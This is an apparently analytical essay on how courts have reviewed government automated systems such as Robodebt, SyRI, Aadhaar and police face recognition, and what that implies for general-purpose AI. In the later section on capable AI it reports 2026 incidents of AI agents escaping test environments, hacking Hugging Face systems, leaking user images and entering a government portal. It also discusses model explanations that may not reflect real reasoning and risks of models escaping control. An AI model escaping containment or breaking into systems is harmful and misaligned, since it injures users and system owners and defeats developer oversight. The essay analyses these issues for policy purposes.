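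Legislatures mostly corrected the faults that judges had found in the text of a law, such as a criminal penalty, a missing complaints procedure or an overly long list of data. They could do this with a few clauses, and a court could check the result. The rulings had much less effect on how officials used the powers they still had. No judge had told Jamaica's ministries that they could not make relief depend on a voluntary card, or told Dutch cities to test their own models. A pastor, an audit office and several newsrooms raised those questions instead.

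Shuttleworth's case may show whether a court can also make officials follow a better law once it exists. If he wins, the ministry can comply quickly by again accepting passports, licences and voter cards, as it did in April.

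## When courts stop a system: the pattern tested on further cases

Shuttleworth's case will add a result to a small and unrepresentative set. The rulings in India, Jamaica, Kenya and the Netherlands are well known because of how they ended, so they cannot show when judicial review works. For example, the claimants who stopped a system had an organisation behind them or held a seat in parliament, but this is weak evidence that such support matters unless claimants who failed elsewhere lacked it. The set also omits systems that nobody challenged in court.

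The four countries suggest six conditions for effective review, meaning review that ends or substantially changes a system while the change can still help the people affected:

1. Somebody sues before the system is in wide use.
2. The claimant has standing, and enough money or backing to see the case through.
3. The claimant can rely on a right that judges will enforce.
4. There is a statute to attack.
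5. The state bears the burden of justification.
6. Officials obey the order.

Cases with other outcomes are a harder test of this list. The most useful are pairs that differ in only one or two respects.

### Two German laws with the same wording

On 16 February 2023, Germany's constitutional court ruled on such a pair, laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link separate databases and search them together to prevent serious crime. The two laws had "essentially the same wording", according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Police in Hesse used their power thousands of times a year, while police in Hamburg had never used theirs. Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) reports that the software came from the US company Palantir.

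Both laws failed the last step of the proportionality test. The judges accepted that preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim, that the searches could help, and that no milder method would work equally well. But the laws set almost no limits on the data or the methods. They allowed self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous a person might be. The police did not yet have the technology for unlimited analysis, but the judges assessed what the laws permitted, as the Hague judges had with SyRI.

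They also required a stronger justification for a more serious intrusion. If a law lets police build a full profile of someone, there must be an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life or liberty. If the law only lets them find what officers could have found more slowly by hand, it may be enough to limit the data's use to the purpose for which police collected it.

The court voided Hamburg's power at once but left Hesse's in force until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because the power might be important for police work. In the meantime, Hesse's officers needed specific facts pointing to a particularly serious crime and reason to expect similar ones that would endanger lives or national security. They had to justify each search in writing and could not use data from phone taps or undercover agents.

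The wording, the judges and the date were the same, so this comparison is unusually good evidence about timing. The court ruled against Hesse's law despite the platform's heavy use, but because of that use it gave the police another seven and a half months under tight limits. The comparison may understate the effect of scale in welfare cases, because people in Hesse did not depend on the police platform for food.

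It was partly luck that the court ruled in Hamburg's case before the police had started using their power. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, brought the complaint with a journalists' union and others, and its *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution* dates the complaint to November 2020. The court took over two years to decide, and the police could have started using the power in that time.

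Early challenges can also fail. In February 2025 two American unions and a retirees' group sued to keep Social Security records from a team at the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office. Within weeks a federal judge in Maryland, Ellen Hollander, blocked most of the team's access, finding that the government had not explained why it needed so much personal data. In June the US Supreme Court lifted the block while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. In January 2026, after the team had had access for months, government lawyers admitted that some of what they had told the court was wrong, and that team members had shared data through an outside server the Social Security Administration had not approved.

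### Face recognition before and after the police wrote rules

Two English cases, six years apart, concern the same technology. Police cameras scan people's faces in a public place, and software compares them with a watchlist. If a face doesn't match, the software deletes its data immediately. If it does match, an officer decides whether to stop the person.

South Wales Police used the system about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a campaigner supported by the civil liberties group Liberty, had been near the cameras twice. He was not on a watchlist, but the police did not dispute that they had recorded his face. This gave him the standing that the two Dutch writers in the SyRI case lacked.

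Edward Bridges lost in the lower court but won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal (*The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable*, 2020). No clear rules governed where police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The data protection impact assessment was deficient because it assumed that the system did not infringe privacy. The police had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required, although the judges saw no clear evidence that it was.

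Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges weighed the system's potentially great benefits against its minor effect on him alone. This approach favours any system that has a small effect on each of many people. If each of 500,000 scans is trivial for the person scanned, no single claimant can get the court to weigh their combined effect.

The court only declared the use unlawful, and the police did not appeal. Forces could use the cameras again if they wrote better rules, and London's Metropolitan Police adopted a detailed policy in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy. Officers had stopped Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024 because the system matched him to a picture of his brother, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

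Their claim failed in April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) explains that the policy allows face recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior approval. The judges found it materially different from the rules in Bridges's case.

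The claimants argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion, and did not raise proportionality or the equality duty. The court therefore refused to admit expert reports on how widely the police could use the cameras and how well they worked, since neither bore on whether the rules were clear enough. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The decision not to raise proportionality was understandable after Bridges had lost on it, but it is harder to explain why the claimants omitted the equality duty, on which Bridges had won.

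The two cases suggest that a court can make police write rules without making them use a system less. During a six-month trial in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned to extend the cameras to the West End by the end of the year, and by November, 100 officers were testing handheld versions, as Big Brother Watch (2026) reported. The claimants plan to appeal, according to Starkey's *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (2026). Bridges also lost initially, so the contrast between the two cases may not last.

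### Robodebt: rulings that nobody had to follow

Australia's government ran a debt-recovery scheme, later called Robodebt, from July 2015 to November 2019. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave a total for a longer period. The scheme divided that total equally among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

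Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then studies for the second half, when she has no wages and lives on a benefit. If the tax record shows only her yearly total, the scheme averages it to A$1,000 a fortnight. She then appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on the benefit, although she declared everything correctly.

Before Robodebt, officials asked the employer or bank for details if the person did not supply them. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) reports that the number of potential debts the agency could raise grew from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's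 *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

In 2016 and 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews official decisions, set aside some debts that people had challenged. In one decision, on 8 March 2017, it held that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes that the government did not appeal, but the government continued to use averaging.

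Accepting defeat benefited the government because first-level tribunal decisions were not public, whereas an appeal to the second level would have been. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to obtain evidence, as finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Each successful claim cancelled one debt, but the scheme continued to produce others.

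Victoria Legal Aid first brought the question to the Federal Court in February 2019, when it sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, who supposedly owed A$3,725. Within a week the agency cut her debt to A$603, and later to zero. The government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. In June, Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case, on behalf of Deanna Amato. Her debt fell from A$3,215 to A$1.48, but her case remained on track for a hearing in December.

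The government conceded before the court ruled. On 19 November it stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and eight days later it agreed to court orders in Amato's favour. The royal commission concluded that officials had been trying to avoid a ruling on averaging, although they had strong indications that they would lose. One of the two departments involved had held legal advice against averaging since 2014. In 2017 it initially withheld that advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, and then sent it with a false explanation.

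The government ended averaging nine and a half months after the first Federal Court claim, but that claim came more than three and a half years into the scheme. Money was probably the main obstacle to suing earlier. The average unlawful debt was about A$4,070, far less than the cost of fighting the government in the Federal Court. The later class action had run up A$8.4 million in reasonable legal costs by 2021. Justice Murphy doubted that a commercial litigation funder would have backed it, and the law firm Gordon Legal took the case on a no-win, no-fee basis.

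The orders in Amato's favour rest on the Social Security Act, because officials had no material that could support the conclusion that she owed money. She did not need a constitutional right to privacy. There was also no Robodebt statute to strike down, and the lack of one weakened the government's position.

The courts learned what officials had known only much later. When Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up". The royal commission then uncovered the legal advice and the efforts to hide it. In June 2026, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach set aside the old settlement and approved a new one with a further A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement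 approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than all the debts it wrongly claimed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that involve significant points of law, and giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Publication would be cheaper and might have ended Robodebt sooner, because lawyers could have shown one claimant's ruling to other claimants.

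### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Many Dutch parents wrongly accused over childcare benefits went to court, and they mostly lost. The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents pay the rest. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the tax administration reclaimed the entire year's benefit. For example, a mother who received €10,000 but paid only €1,800 of the €2,000 she owed the nursery herself would have to repay the full €10,000.

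The country's highest court for such disputes, a division of the Council of State, accepted this all-or-nothing rule for years, and lower courts generally followed it. On 23 October 2019 the division reversed its position and held that the tax administration could reduce a benefit in proportion to what the parent had failed to pay. The judges did not need a new statute to do this, so they could have done it earlier. In a 2021 review of its own record, the division acknowledged that it had kept to the strict rule for too long, and its president apologised.

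The tax administration also used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and one factor in the model was whether the applicant was Dutch. The data protection authority found this discriminatory in 2020. But in a typical appeal, the judges considered whether the parent had proof of payment, not why officials had checked her application.

These parents had standing, a court and a statute to argue about, but no judges willing to question the tax administration's reading of it. In the month the Council of State gave up the rule, the Hague District Court was hearing a challenge to the whole of SyRI. The parents' cases, by contrast, came one at a time, and a judge who sees only one may mistake a harsh result for an exception. The highest court had seen many of these cases, so this cannot excuse it.

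### Mauritius: the same card before another body

Madhewoo bore the burden of proof in Mauritius and lost his challenge to compulsory fingerprinting. But the judges there also objected to storing fingerprints centrally, which led the government to keep them only on the chips in the cards.

Madhewoo then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of experts that monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. In 2021 it found that Mauritius had violated his privacy. He had argued that someone could copy the fingerprints from a card. The committee could not conclude that the safeguards were adequate, because the government had given it too little information about how it protected the fingerprints.

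The committee dealt mainly with the security of the card, so the two bodies were answering slightly different questions. It asked Mauritius to review the storage of fingerprints on the cards, but it cannot enforce its views, and its finding came about eight years after the government introduced the scheme.

### The conditions against the outcomes

The table sets five of the six conditions against the results. It leaves out obedience, which matters only once a claimant has won something.

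| Case | Early challenge | Organised backing | Source of the right | Statute to attack | Burden on the state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica, NIDS | Yes | Yes | Constitution | Yes | Yes | Act void |
| Hamburg, police data | Yes | Yes | Constitution | Yes | Yes | Power void |
| Hesse, police data | No | Yes | Constitution | Yes | Yes | Power kept briefly, under limits |
| Netherlands, SyRI | Partly | Yes | European Convention | Yes | Mostly | Legal basis removed |
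| Kenya, Huduma Namba | Partly | Yes | Constitution and statute | Yes | Yes | Halted until conditions met |
| South Wales, face recognition | Partly | Yes | European Convention and statute | No | On bias checks | Use declared unlawful |
| India, Aadhaar | No | Yes | Constitution | Yes | On banks, hardly on welfare | Mostly upheld |
| Mauritius, identity card | No | Little | Constitution | Yes | No | Card upheld, central store rejected |
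| London, face recognition | No | Yes | European Convention | No | Barely tested | Upheld |
| United States, Social Security data | Yes | Yes | Statute | No | At first | Block lifted |
| Australia, Robodebt | No | From 2019 | Statute | No | No | Ended after four years |
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | No | Rarely | Statute | Yes | No | Harsh rule upheld for years |

Which side bore the burden of proof fits the results best. The state had to justify itself in the first five cases and lost all of them. Individuals had to prove their case in Mauritius, under Robodebt and in the childcare cases, where the courts helped late or only in part. The pattern also appears within individual cases. India's government lost on bank accounts, where the judges made it meet its burden, and won on welfare, where they mostly did not. South Wales Police lost on bias because they had not made the enquiries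 required of them.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Robodebt made people disprove a debt and the childcare rule made them prove a payment, which is different from the burden of justifying a limit on a right. Second, judges have some discretion over how strictly they apply that burden. A judge who already thinks a system is harmless may ask less of the government, so the burden may partly result from the judge's view rather than explain it.

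Organised backing looks almost necessary for stopping a system in court. Amato and Masterton could sue because a public legal service took their cases, and Robodebt ended within the year. But well-supported claimants lost in London and at the US Supreme Court, and won only limited changes in India, so backing mostly determines whether a court hears the case.

Timing matters less than the four main cases suggest. A court ruled against Hesse's law even though the police already relied on it, and the block in the American case did not last even though the unions sued almost immediately. But an early challenge makes it easier for a court to choose a drastic remedy, as in Jamaica and Hamburg.

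A claimant can win without a statute to challenge. Bridges won partly because the rules were not detailed enough, and Amato won because no statute allowed what officials had done. The claimant does need some law that officials must comply with, but every claimant in the table had one, so these cases cannot show what happens without it.

A ruling can stop a system only if officials obey it, and its formal status does not guarantee that they will. Officials disregarded tribunal decisions in Australia and largely got around interim orders in India. Kenya's government introduced Maisha Namba with the same omission that had halted the Huduma Card. South Wales Police, by contrast, accepted their defeat. Officials seem to find a decision easiest to ignore when it covers only one person or when nobody can readily check whether they have complied.

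The failures suggest a seventh condition, that the claimant must get a court to examine the system itself and not just her own case. Robodebt survived case after case until Amato's lawyers forced the government to face a hearing on income averaging. Claimants in Jamaica, Germany and the SyRI case challenged the law from the start. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on these cases, so they cannot also be used to test it.

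### How little a dozen cases can prove

Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so 12 cases cannot cover even half the combinations. That makes it impossible to separate the effects of conditions that usually occur together. For example, most claimants who sued early also had an organisation's backing, because organisations watch for new laws, while individuals usually notice a system only when it affects them.

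The match between who bore the burden and how the cases ended could also be chance. In five of the eight clearest cases, the state had to justify itself and lost. In the other three, the individual bore the burden and got little or late help. If the burden made no difference, a perfect match would occur by chance once in 56 tries. If five conditions were tried, each splitting the cases five to three, the chance that at least one would match is about 1 in 12. The real chance is higher, because entries such as "mostly" are judgments made after the result was known, and because Hesse and Hamburg are a single ruling.

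Few courts have decided cases of this kind. Appelman and colleagues noted in 2021 that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet considered an automated decision-making system run by a public authority, although it had often ruled on surveillance.

The absence of cases that never produced a public ruling is a bigger gap. Anyone collecting published judgments on Robodebt in 2018 would have missed the tribunal decisions that had already found averaging unlawful, and might have concluded the scheme was sound. A fairer test would start with a list of government systems, drawn up before anyone knew which would end up in court, and follow them all for several years.

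## What the cases imply for more capable AI

Most of the systems in these cases did one narrow job, such as comparing a fingerprint, scoring a household, averaging an income or matching a face. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can draft a letter, summarise a claimant's file or judge an application, depending on what an official types in. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using other software. Governments are adopting both. On 29 September 2026 President Trump unveiled America.gov, which Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an AI-powered front door to federal services.

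### The first lawsuits

So far these models have come up in court mostly in disputes about something else. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted in a ruling on immigration agents' use of force that one agent had asked ChatGPT to write his report from a short description and some images. She thought this made such reports less credible. In another American case, scholarly associations sued over cancelled humanities grants. Evidence showed that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency had asked ChatGPT whether individual grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion.

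The biggest dispute began when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the Defense Department use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) explains that the department designated the company a supply chain risk, which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction (O'Keefe, 2026, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*). The company was still fighting the designation in court in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

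Lin acted against the executive within weeks, in a dispute about one of the world's most advanced models. But the claimant was a rich company defending its own business, and the people the department might have watched were not parties to the case. If Anthropic had accepted the department's terms, there would have been no lawsuit, and the public might never have learned of them.

### Speed

The SyRI case took 22 months from claim to judgment, and the German police case took 27. The quickest of the main rulings, in Jamaica and in the second Kenyan case, each took 11 months. AI developers release new versions of their leading models every few months. If a supplier replaced its model every four months, a ministry would be using the sixth version by the end of a 22-month case.

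This matters less when the claimant challenges a law. The judges in The Hague and Germany assessed what the legislation allowed, so a new version of the software would have made no difference. Evidence is harder to rely on, because an error rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. A ministry could also retire the disputed model and tell the court there was nothing left to decide, much as the Australian government did when it cut Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero. A judge can deal with both problems by ordering the ministry to test each new model before using it and to file the results.

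Agents can also do harm faster than a court can respond. Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, could raise 20,000 potential debts a week. Kenya's High Court issued its first interim order against Huduma Namba 17 days after mass enrolment began, which is quick for a court, but Robodebt could have raised almost 50,000 potential debts in that time.

A government can cancel a debt and refund the money, but some harms are permanent. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists incidents from 2026 in which unreleased models escaped their test environments. In one, 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. OpenAI agents also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. An interim order could not have prevented any of this, because nobody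 outside OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

### What counts as an explanation

The Dutch government could have told the Hague judges much more about how SyRI scored people, but chose not to. A ministry that used a large language model could not fully explain the model's output even if it wanted to. The output depends on billions of numerical weights that a computer sets during training, and the model's developers cannot fully trace why it gave one answer rather than another. Officials could ask the model for a reason, but its reply would also be generated text and might not match what actually produced the answer.

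If the Dutch ruling requires a complete account of how each score arises, no ministry could lawfully flag people for fraud using a model whose scores cannot be fully explained. The judgment also supports a less demanding reading, under which other safeguards, such as tests of what the model does, could make up for the lack of a full explanation.

Suppose a tool flags 80 of 1,000 benefit files for investigation. An expert changes the country of birth in every file from the Netherlands to Morocco, changes nothing else, and runs the tool again. This time it flags 120. A judge can conclude that the tool treats people differently because of where they were born, without knowing how it does so. The Hague court had no such evidence about SyRI. But testers find only the biases they look for, and a model might infer someone's origin from a surname that the expert left unchanged.

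Test results also don't show an individual claimant why the tool flagged her. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue that people must be able to challenge government decisions effectively, and note that the US Constitution often requires this as part of due process. They add that individual challenges can reveal systemic errors.

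A court can protect this ability by requiring an official to give facts and reasons that would justify the decision without the model. Deanna Amato won on similar grounds, because officials had no material that could support her supposed debt. But an official might ask the model to write the reasons as well, and a judge would then need to know what the official had checked independently.

General-purpose models are in one respect easier to examine than SyRI, because officials instruct them in ordinary language and a judge can read those instructions if the agency kept a record. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often forbid the developer to retain any data. If the agency keeps no logs either, a court will have the same difficulty the Dutch parliament had over Capelle, where the ministry had destroyed the project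 data.

### The EU's duties on public bodies

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes several of these safeguards legal duties for "high-risk" systems. The Act's third annex lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, such as border control, much police work and deciding who is eligible for public benefits.

Under Article 27, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most of the systems in the annex. So must a private company that provides a public service. The assessment has to cover:

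- the process in which the body will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the body will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The body must then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator for the Act, and update the assessment when the facts change. The table compares this and other duties with problems in the earlier cases.

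| Duty under the AI Act | What a public body must do | Earlier case where this was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Assess the risks to rights before first use | SyRI, with one data protection assessment for the whole legislation |
| Notice (Article 26) | Tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them | SyRI, whose subjects were not told about risk reports |
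| Registration (Articles 26 and 49) | Use only registered systems, and file a summary of the assessment in an EU database | Huduma Card, with an assessment the ministry did not promptly publish |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision, on request | SyRI, whose risk model stayed secret |

The part of the database that covers policing, migration and border control is not public, although people are especially unlikely to discover systems in these areas for themselves.

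The duties in Articles 26 and 27 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records. The European Union postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, the right to an explanation has little practical effect because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

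The new duties do not apply to systems already in use until their design changes significantly, although the 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for those used by public authorities. A ministry that launches a benefits model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without an Article 27 assessment. This delay rewards early deployment, as Aadhaar's growth before the judgment arguably did. It helps users of general-purpose models less, because replacing the underlying model may well count as a significant change. That could also tempt a ministry to keep an outdated model to put off the assessment.

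The assessment shares the main weakness of Kenya's, which is that the agency assesses itself. The regulator receives the results but does not have to approve them. Kenya's data protection act also requires an assessment of whether the system is necessary and proportionate, but Article 27 does not. A public body in the EU has to assess this under the GDPR instead, if the processing of personal data is likely to be high-risk.

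The Act may also miss some of the systems that courts have stopped. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it almost certainly would not cover Robodebt's averaging. It might not cover SyRI either, if SyRI was as simple as the Dutch government said. But a welfare office that uses a general chatbot to decide who gets benefits may legally become the provider of a high-risk system, with most of a developer's duties, even if a caseworker started using the chatbot without telling anyone.

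### When there is no statute to challenge

Julian Robinson could challenge the Jamaican scheme before it started because Parliament had published an Act. A government that buys access to an AI model may need no new law, and its contract may be secret. Goodwin and Salem argue that dependence on private AI moves policy from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, without public input. Normally only the parties can enforce a contract, so a government's promise not to use a model for surveillance protects citizens only as long as the company insists on it.

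The lack of a statute can help a claimant where the constitution requires a basis in law. India's Supreme Court struck down the compulsory linking of Aadhaar to phone numbers partly because no law supported it, and Edward Bridges won because South Wales Police had no clear rules on where to use face recognition. But a department usually has a general power to buy software, so a claimant has to identify a particular use that affects people's rights and find someone it has affected.

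Voluntary commitments by AI companies give her even less to rely on. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that the one-page document sets out four layers of checks, including outside assessments and independent board-level supervision. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

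Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the accord if a company breaks it. If the company lied to its customers about having been audited, they might have a claim under consumer law, but only over the lie. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so Congress could later make the same promises enforceable.

The government's own review of advanced models is also voluntary. Fortune (2026) describes the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June as a collaboration with participating companies. Three months later, the framework for these reviews was still not public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to the most advanced systems. A judge cannot easily decide whether officials followed rules that nobody outside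 the process has seen.

### Rights against companies

Constitutional rights mostly restrain the state because the state can tax, search and imprison people, and they cannot switch to a competitor. The US Supreme Court held in 1883 that the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection, limits the actions of states, not of private persons. The European Convention on Human Rights likewise binds governments, although it sometimes requires them to protect people from one another. An American who objects to how a chatbot company uses her data therefore has to rely on ordinary law, such as a privacy statute or contract law.

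Applying constitutional rights only against the state works less well when a few companies run systems that whole populations use. Some newer constitutions go further. Jamaica's charter also binds private persons and companies where the nature of the right allows it, and Kenya's bill of rights binds "all persons".

Kenya's High Court relied on both the country's constitution and a statute in a case about Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project. Worldcoin's operators scanned people's irises and faces with a device called the Orb, and gave each person tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or US$50. They enrolled more than 300,000 people in Kenya, according to Michalsons, a South African law firm. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that the operators stored the data on Amazon servers in South Africa.

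The Katiba Institute and four other organisations applied to the High Court of Kenya in August 2023 and won in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). Justice Roselyne Aburili found that the companies had not done a proper data protection impact assessment, had started processing data without valid registration, and had ignored the Data Commissioner's instructions to limit what they did. She held that people had not consented freely, because the offer of tokens put pressure on those who needed money, and the companies had not adequately explained the risks.

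The companies argued that the organisations should have complained to the commissioner first. Aburili answered that only people whose data the companies held could do so, as Justice Ngaah had held in the Huduma Card case. She ruled that courts can issue judicial review orders against a private company that performs a public function or violates constitutional rights. She prohibited the companies from collecting more data without an adequate assessment or with consent obtained through tokens, and ordered them to destroy the data they held within seven days under the commissioner's supervision. The Katiba Institute later welcomed the deletion.

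Aburili could rely mainly on the Data Protection Act because section 31 applied to Worldcoin as it had to Huduma Namba. She did not have to decide what a general right to privacy requires of a cryptocurrency company. In countries whose constitutions bind only the state, claimants could make most of the same argument against a company under a data protection law. Aburili also gave a stronger remedy against Worldcoin than Ngaah had given against the state, perhaps partly because people did not need a Worldcoin iris scan to collect a pension.

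Kenyan courts would find an AI developer harder to reach than Worldcoin. Worldcoin needed local agents to operate its Orbs, and the judge accepted that the claimants could serve court papers on those agents. A chatbot company can have millions of Kenyan users without employing anyone in the country. Data is also harder to delete once a company has trained a model on it, because deleting the files does not remove what the model learned. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete its users' photos and the face recognition models it had trained on them. Retraining a leading general-purpose model would cost far more, so a judge would probably hesitate to order it.

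Data protection law also covers only some of the risks. It would apply to a company that trains a model on medical records, but not obviously to one that releases a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Who has to prove the danger

In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would deal with risks like these, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over US$1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

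Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the model's independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

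The draft follows the same principle as the cases in which the state lost because it had to justify itself, though it seems to reverse them. In Jamaica, the state had to justify limiting people's rights, and under the draft it would have to justify limiting a company's freedom to release a product. Chief Justice Sykes also refused to defer to the government. Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since the Defense Department had just tried to punish it.

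But Sykes put the burden on the state partly because it held the relevant information. With an advanced model, the developer has most of the information, because it has run the tests, seen the incidents and decided what to record. Under the draft, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, which would help. But the developer could pay the evaluators, who would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. If those audits find few problems, the department will have little evidence to show a judge.

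The word "imminent" would also keep courts from blocking some models with a high expected death toll. Suppose experts agree that a model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people within the next two years. The expected toll is 500 deaths, ten times the draft's threshold of 50, but a judge who asks whether an attack is probable and close would refuse to block the model. Legislators solved this problem for medicines by making manufacturers prove safety before selling them. The same rule for AI would delay many harmless models, but it would put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence.

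Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 with standards and licensing for evaluators. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said the draft left out some measures the company would like to see in law, in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

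### Whether courts can check such systems

The best reason to think courts can review more capable AI is that judges have rarely needed to understand the software. Jamaica's judges ruled on an Act before anyone had built the system. German judges reviewed two police laws, and Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because a yearly average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In each case the court asked what the law allowed and what the state could prove.

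A more capable model does not make those questions harder, and it may weaken the state's position. The German court required a stronger justification for a more serious intrusion, and a ministry that cannot explain its system will find it harder to justify the intrusion. A court's order also binds the minister rather than the model, so officials can revoke an agent's access to a benefits database if a judge tells them to, however advanced the agent is.

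This argument is convincing for welfare, licences and immigration, where a decision usually produces a letter that someone can take to a lawyer. It is much weaker for secret uses. In *Clapper v Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared the government was intercepting their calls abroad could not sue, because they had not shown that interception was "certainly impending". The two Dutch writers in the SyRI case failed for a similar reason. Someone whose messages were processed by a classified model would also struggle to show it, and a model can process far more messages than human analysts can.

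Governments would also depend more on AI agents than India did on Aadhaar. If the Supreme Court had stopped Aadhaar, clerks could have gone back to ration cards. If an agency has replaced 2,000 caseworkers with AI agents, an order to switch the agents off leaves nobody to process claims, so the judge has to choose between letting unlawful decisions continue and having no claims decided. A court could prevent this by ordering the agency to keep a way for people to have their claims handled by staff from the start of the case, as the Kenyan judge did with paper logbooks, but only if someone sues before the staff have gone.

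The most serious objection is that courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings. Forethought argues that governments are accountable partly because civil servants and soldiers can refuse or delay orders that are clearly wrong, and that AI systems could replace them. A minister who wanted to ignore a court would then need fewer people to cooperate. Making the AI systems reliably obedient does not solve this, because they might obey the minister. Designers could build them to refuse unlawful instructions, but somebody would have to decide whose reading of the law they follow.

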